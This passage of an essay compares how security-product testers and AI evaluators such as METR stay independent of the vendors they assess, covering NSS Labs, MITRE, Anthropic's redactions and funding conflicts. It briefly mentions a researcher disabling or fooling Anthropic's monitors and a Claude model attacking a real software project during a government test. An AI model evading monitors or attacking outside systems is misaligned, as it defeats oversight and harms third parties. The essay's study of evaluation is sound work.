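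Even without a proven boycott, the dispute shows how a vendor can burden a lab that tests its products. CrowdStrike failed to stop the report, but NSS Labs spent two years in litigation over it. TechTarget reports that NSS Labs hid the names of vendors that scored badly in its 2019 test of similar products, an approach its chief executive, Jason Brvenik, called "promote, not demote." We don't know whether the lawsuits influenced this decision, but buyers could no longer learn from the report which products to avoid.

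The dispute also shows that the tester can be wrong when a vendor complains. NSS Labs opposed giving vendors advance notice, but with some notice CrowdStrike might have seen that the prevention features were off and caught NSS Labs' mistake. A better rule would let vendors check the settings before a test without letting them see the attacks.

### Vendors that leave a test

A vendor can often decline to take a test it dislikes. Poireault reports that 30 vendors took part in MITRE's evaluation of EDR products in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to concentrate on customers and its product plans, and the other two gave almost identical reasons. Yet Microsoft had used its MITRE results in its marketing as recently as the previous December. Palo Alto Networks added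 that it still took other independent tests, including those of SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) reports that MITRE's Charles Clancy accepted part of the blame for the withdrawals. He agreed that taking part uses a lot of vendors' staff time and conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives, and it planned to bring the forum back for 2026. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the vendor ManageEngine, noted that MITRE had started recording alert volume in 2024 and added cloud systems in 2025. Both changes made the test more useful to buyers but made it harder for vendors to look good.

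Others thought the test had lost its purpose. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike advertised its 100% score three months later.

Palo Alto Networks had claimed perfect results in the previous two rounds, so it had little to gain by returning. The cost of taking part also gives every vendor an innocent reason to stay away, so buyers can't conclude that Microsoft's product would have done badly in 2025. They also can't compare it with CrowdStrike's on that year's attacks. Economists have an argument for why absences shouldn't matter. If buyers assume the worst about every absent vendor, the best of them will take the test to prove the buyers wrong, then the next best, until only the worst product is missing. But this only works if vendors have no innocent reason to stay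 away.

MITRE depends on vendors volunteering for its test. They may leave if it makes the test harder, and reviving the forum to win them back would give them more say over what it tests.

### SE Labs' PIVOT programme

SE Labs, a British laboratory, launched a rival programme called PIVOT in September 2026. Poireault reports that its hackers had been attacking products since July, imitating state-backed groups and the criminals behind recent major breaches. The testers follow each attack from beginning to end, so SE Labs can distinguish a product that stops an attack before it does serious harm from one that notices the attack but lets the intruder go further. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have said they are taking part. SE Labs planned to finish testing in October and publish results in January 2027.

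Before it publishes, SE Labs will show the underlying evidence to analysts at Forrester and Gartner, which both advise technology buyers. The analysts could catch an error like the one NSS Labs made if they examine the products' settings as well as the scores. They offer less protection against vendors' influence, because Forrester and Gartner also sell services to vendors.

SE Labs also intends the early results to help vendors find gaps in their products. That should benefit customers, but in January buyers should ask whether a vendor could withdraw after seeing its results. If so, the published results may leave out the worst products. Buyers should also ask who paid for the tests.

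### What METR may publish about Anthropic

NSS Labs could buy Falcon from a reseller, but evaluators of an unreleased AI model need its developer's permission. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The terms can vary a lot even for one evaluator at one company within a few months, as they did in METR's work at Anthropic.

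METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model and did not pay it. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, but Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the draft, and readers can't tell which sentences came from Anthropic.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, or remove any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they adjusted some wording after its comments but did not change their conclusions. The review was highly critical, so Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to avoid embarrassment. But if it had, the public might never have known the review existed.

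METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating had different terms. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. If METR hadn't had that right, readers might not have known how much of the key evidence was missing. In March, by contrast, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had examined five of Anthropic's redactions and found them broadly acceptable.

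Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Even when a company has good commercial reasons to keep evidence secret, doing so can leave the public with little basis for judgment.

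Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The access was still valuable because it let METR suggest a correction that no one could have made from the public report alone. In that report, published in August, Anthropic described the speed-up of its research from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

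In October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR employees get desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They don't see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to say publicly how much access it actually received.

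These terms are much better than a veto, because a company that can only remove passages can't hide that a review exists. Much now depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. A month before the detailed terms came out, SE Gyges rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

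Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid while most people who can evaluate these models could just as easily work for the companies that build them.

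METR's funding is also disputed. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably manage without free use of Claude. The objection about funders remains, because a donor with shares in Anthropic has an interest in what METR finds.

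The objection that METR is too small is weaker. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can't watch everything or promise to find every fault. But a small team can still find serious ones: one METR researcher needed only a few weeks inside Anthropic to disable or fool some of its monitors.

Gyges gives the least weight to Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement, but this may be the hardest problem to solve. Anthropic admits METR voluntarily, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiners. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the companies they evaluate. METR comes closer to financial independence than to operational independence, because it can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access.

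Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct the impression that it resembles a regulator. That seems unfair, because METR said in 2024 that it didn't claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, it also admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, offers a better defence. If the evidence were published, as Cotra wants, outside scientists could judge the evaluators too, and companies would gain less from choosing friendly ones. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they could interpret the evidence themselves. This answers worries about friendships and funding well, because a biased reading of public evidence is easy to challenge. It works much less well for the November assessment, which was heavily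 redacted.

### Changing who pays

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For some of them, a new scheme assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked a sample of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. The scheme changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

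The alert agent's customers could try something similar. If 200 of them each paid $1,500, they would have $300,000 to hire a laboratory at a fixed fee, and the vendor would have no say in the choice. But a customer who paid nothing could still read the published results, so each would be tempted to let the others pay.

AI developers have not yet adopted such a system. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic thinks governments or a fund with several contributors should eventually pay evaluators, but neither kind of funding exists, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic is also discussing with METR and other non-profits whether those organizations could fund some of their embedded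 work themselves.

### Supervising the auditors

In financial auditing, the company still pays the auditor, but supervision can limit the conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after a large accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required a committee of each company's board, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

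Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that were open to inspection with those that weren't. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about their clients' survival. But inspection didn't make audits reliable. In 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

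Nobody inspects AI auditors in this way. In security testing, AMTSO checks whether tests follow its standard, but most of its members are vendors, so it is poorly placed to protect testers from them.

### Protecting testers from vendors

Many software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's permission. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using one because its wording misled customers about their rights. The ruling did not make all such clauses illegal.

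Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. This reassures researchers, but it doesn't prevent a vendor from suing them for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harms, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms of service.

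A law that voided DeWitt clauses would cost little and would help with products that anyone can buy, but it would not help an evaluator who needs access to an unreleased model. It might have spared NSS Labs part of its fight over licences, though it would not have prevented the lab's mistake with Falcon's settings.

### Making tests compulsory

Regulators already require some adversarial tests of the organisations that buy security products. Since January 2025, EU law has required certain large financial firms to have testers attack their live systems, using real intruders' methods, at least once every three years. Such a test covers a firm's staff and procedures as well as the security products it uses, and a vendor can't prevent it by refusing to take part. There is little evidence yet on whether these tests reduce successful attacks.

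A compulsory test isn't necessarily demanding. Ross Anderson observed in *Why Information Security Is Hard* that when vendors choose and pay the laboratories that certify their products, they have a reason to look for the one that will ask the fewest questions. Making a test of alert agents compulsory could worsen this problem by giving every vendor a reason to look for a lenient laboratory. Someone other than the vendors would need to assign the laboratories, as in Gujarat.

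The rules for AI models are vaguer. An EU code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the word. A developer could consider ten days of querying a model appropriate, while an evaluator might want to see its internals.

Large customers could achieve some of this without a law. If the biggest banks refused to consider any EDR product that hadn't been through a particular test, few vendors would decline the test for lack of time.

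### Government evaluators

The British government supervised the evaluators of one vendor, Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearance examined its products. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but from 2014 a board led by a senior British intelligence official oversaw its work. The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and gave only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.

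Evaluators can reach harsh conclusions about the company that pays them if someone else protects their independence. However, the board also found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised in the board's previous report. The evaluators struggled to confirm that the code they inspected matched the software running in British networks. A customer whose alert agent runs on a rented AI model would face much the same problem.

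The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to an independent government evaluator, because the state funds it. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Public funding doesn't prevent mistakes either. In July 2026, the institute's own test set-up let Claude Mythos 5 attack a real software project. The institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of the incident, so readers did not have to rely on either one's account of its own conduct.
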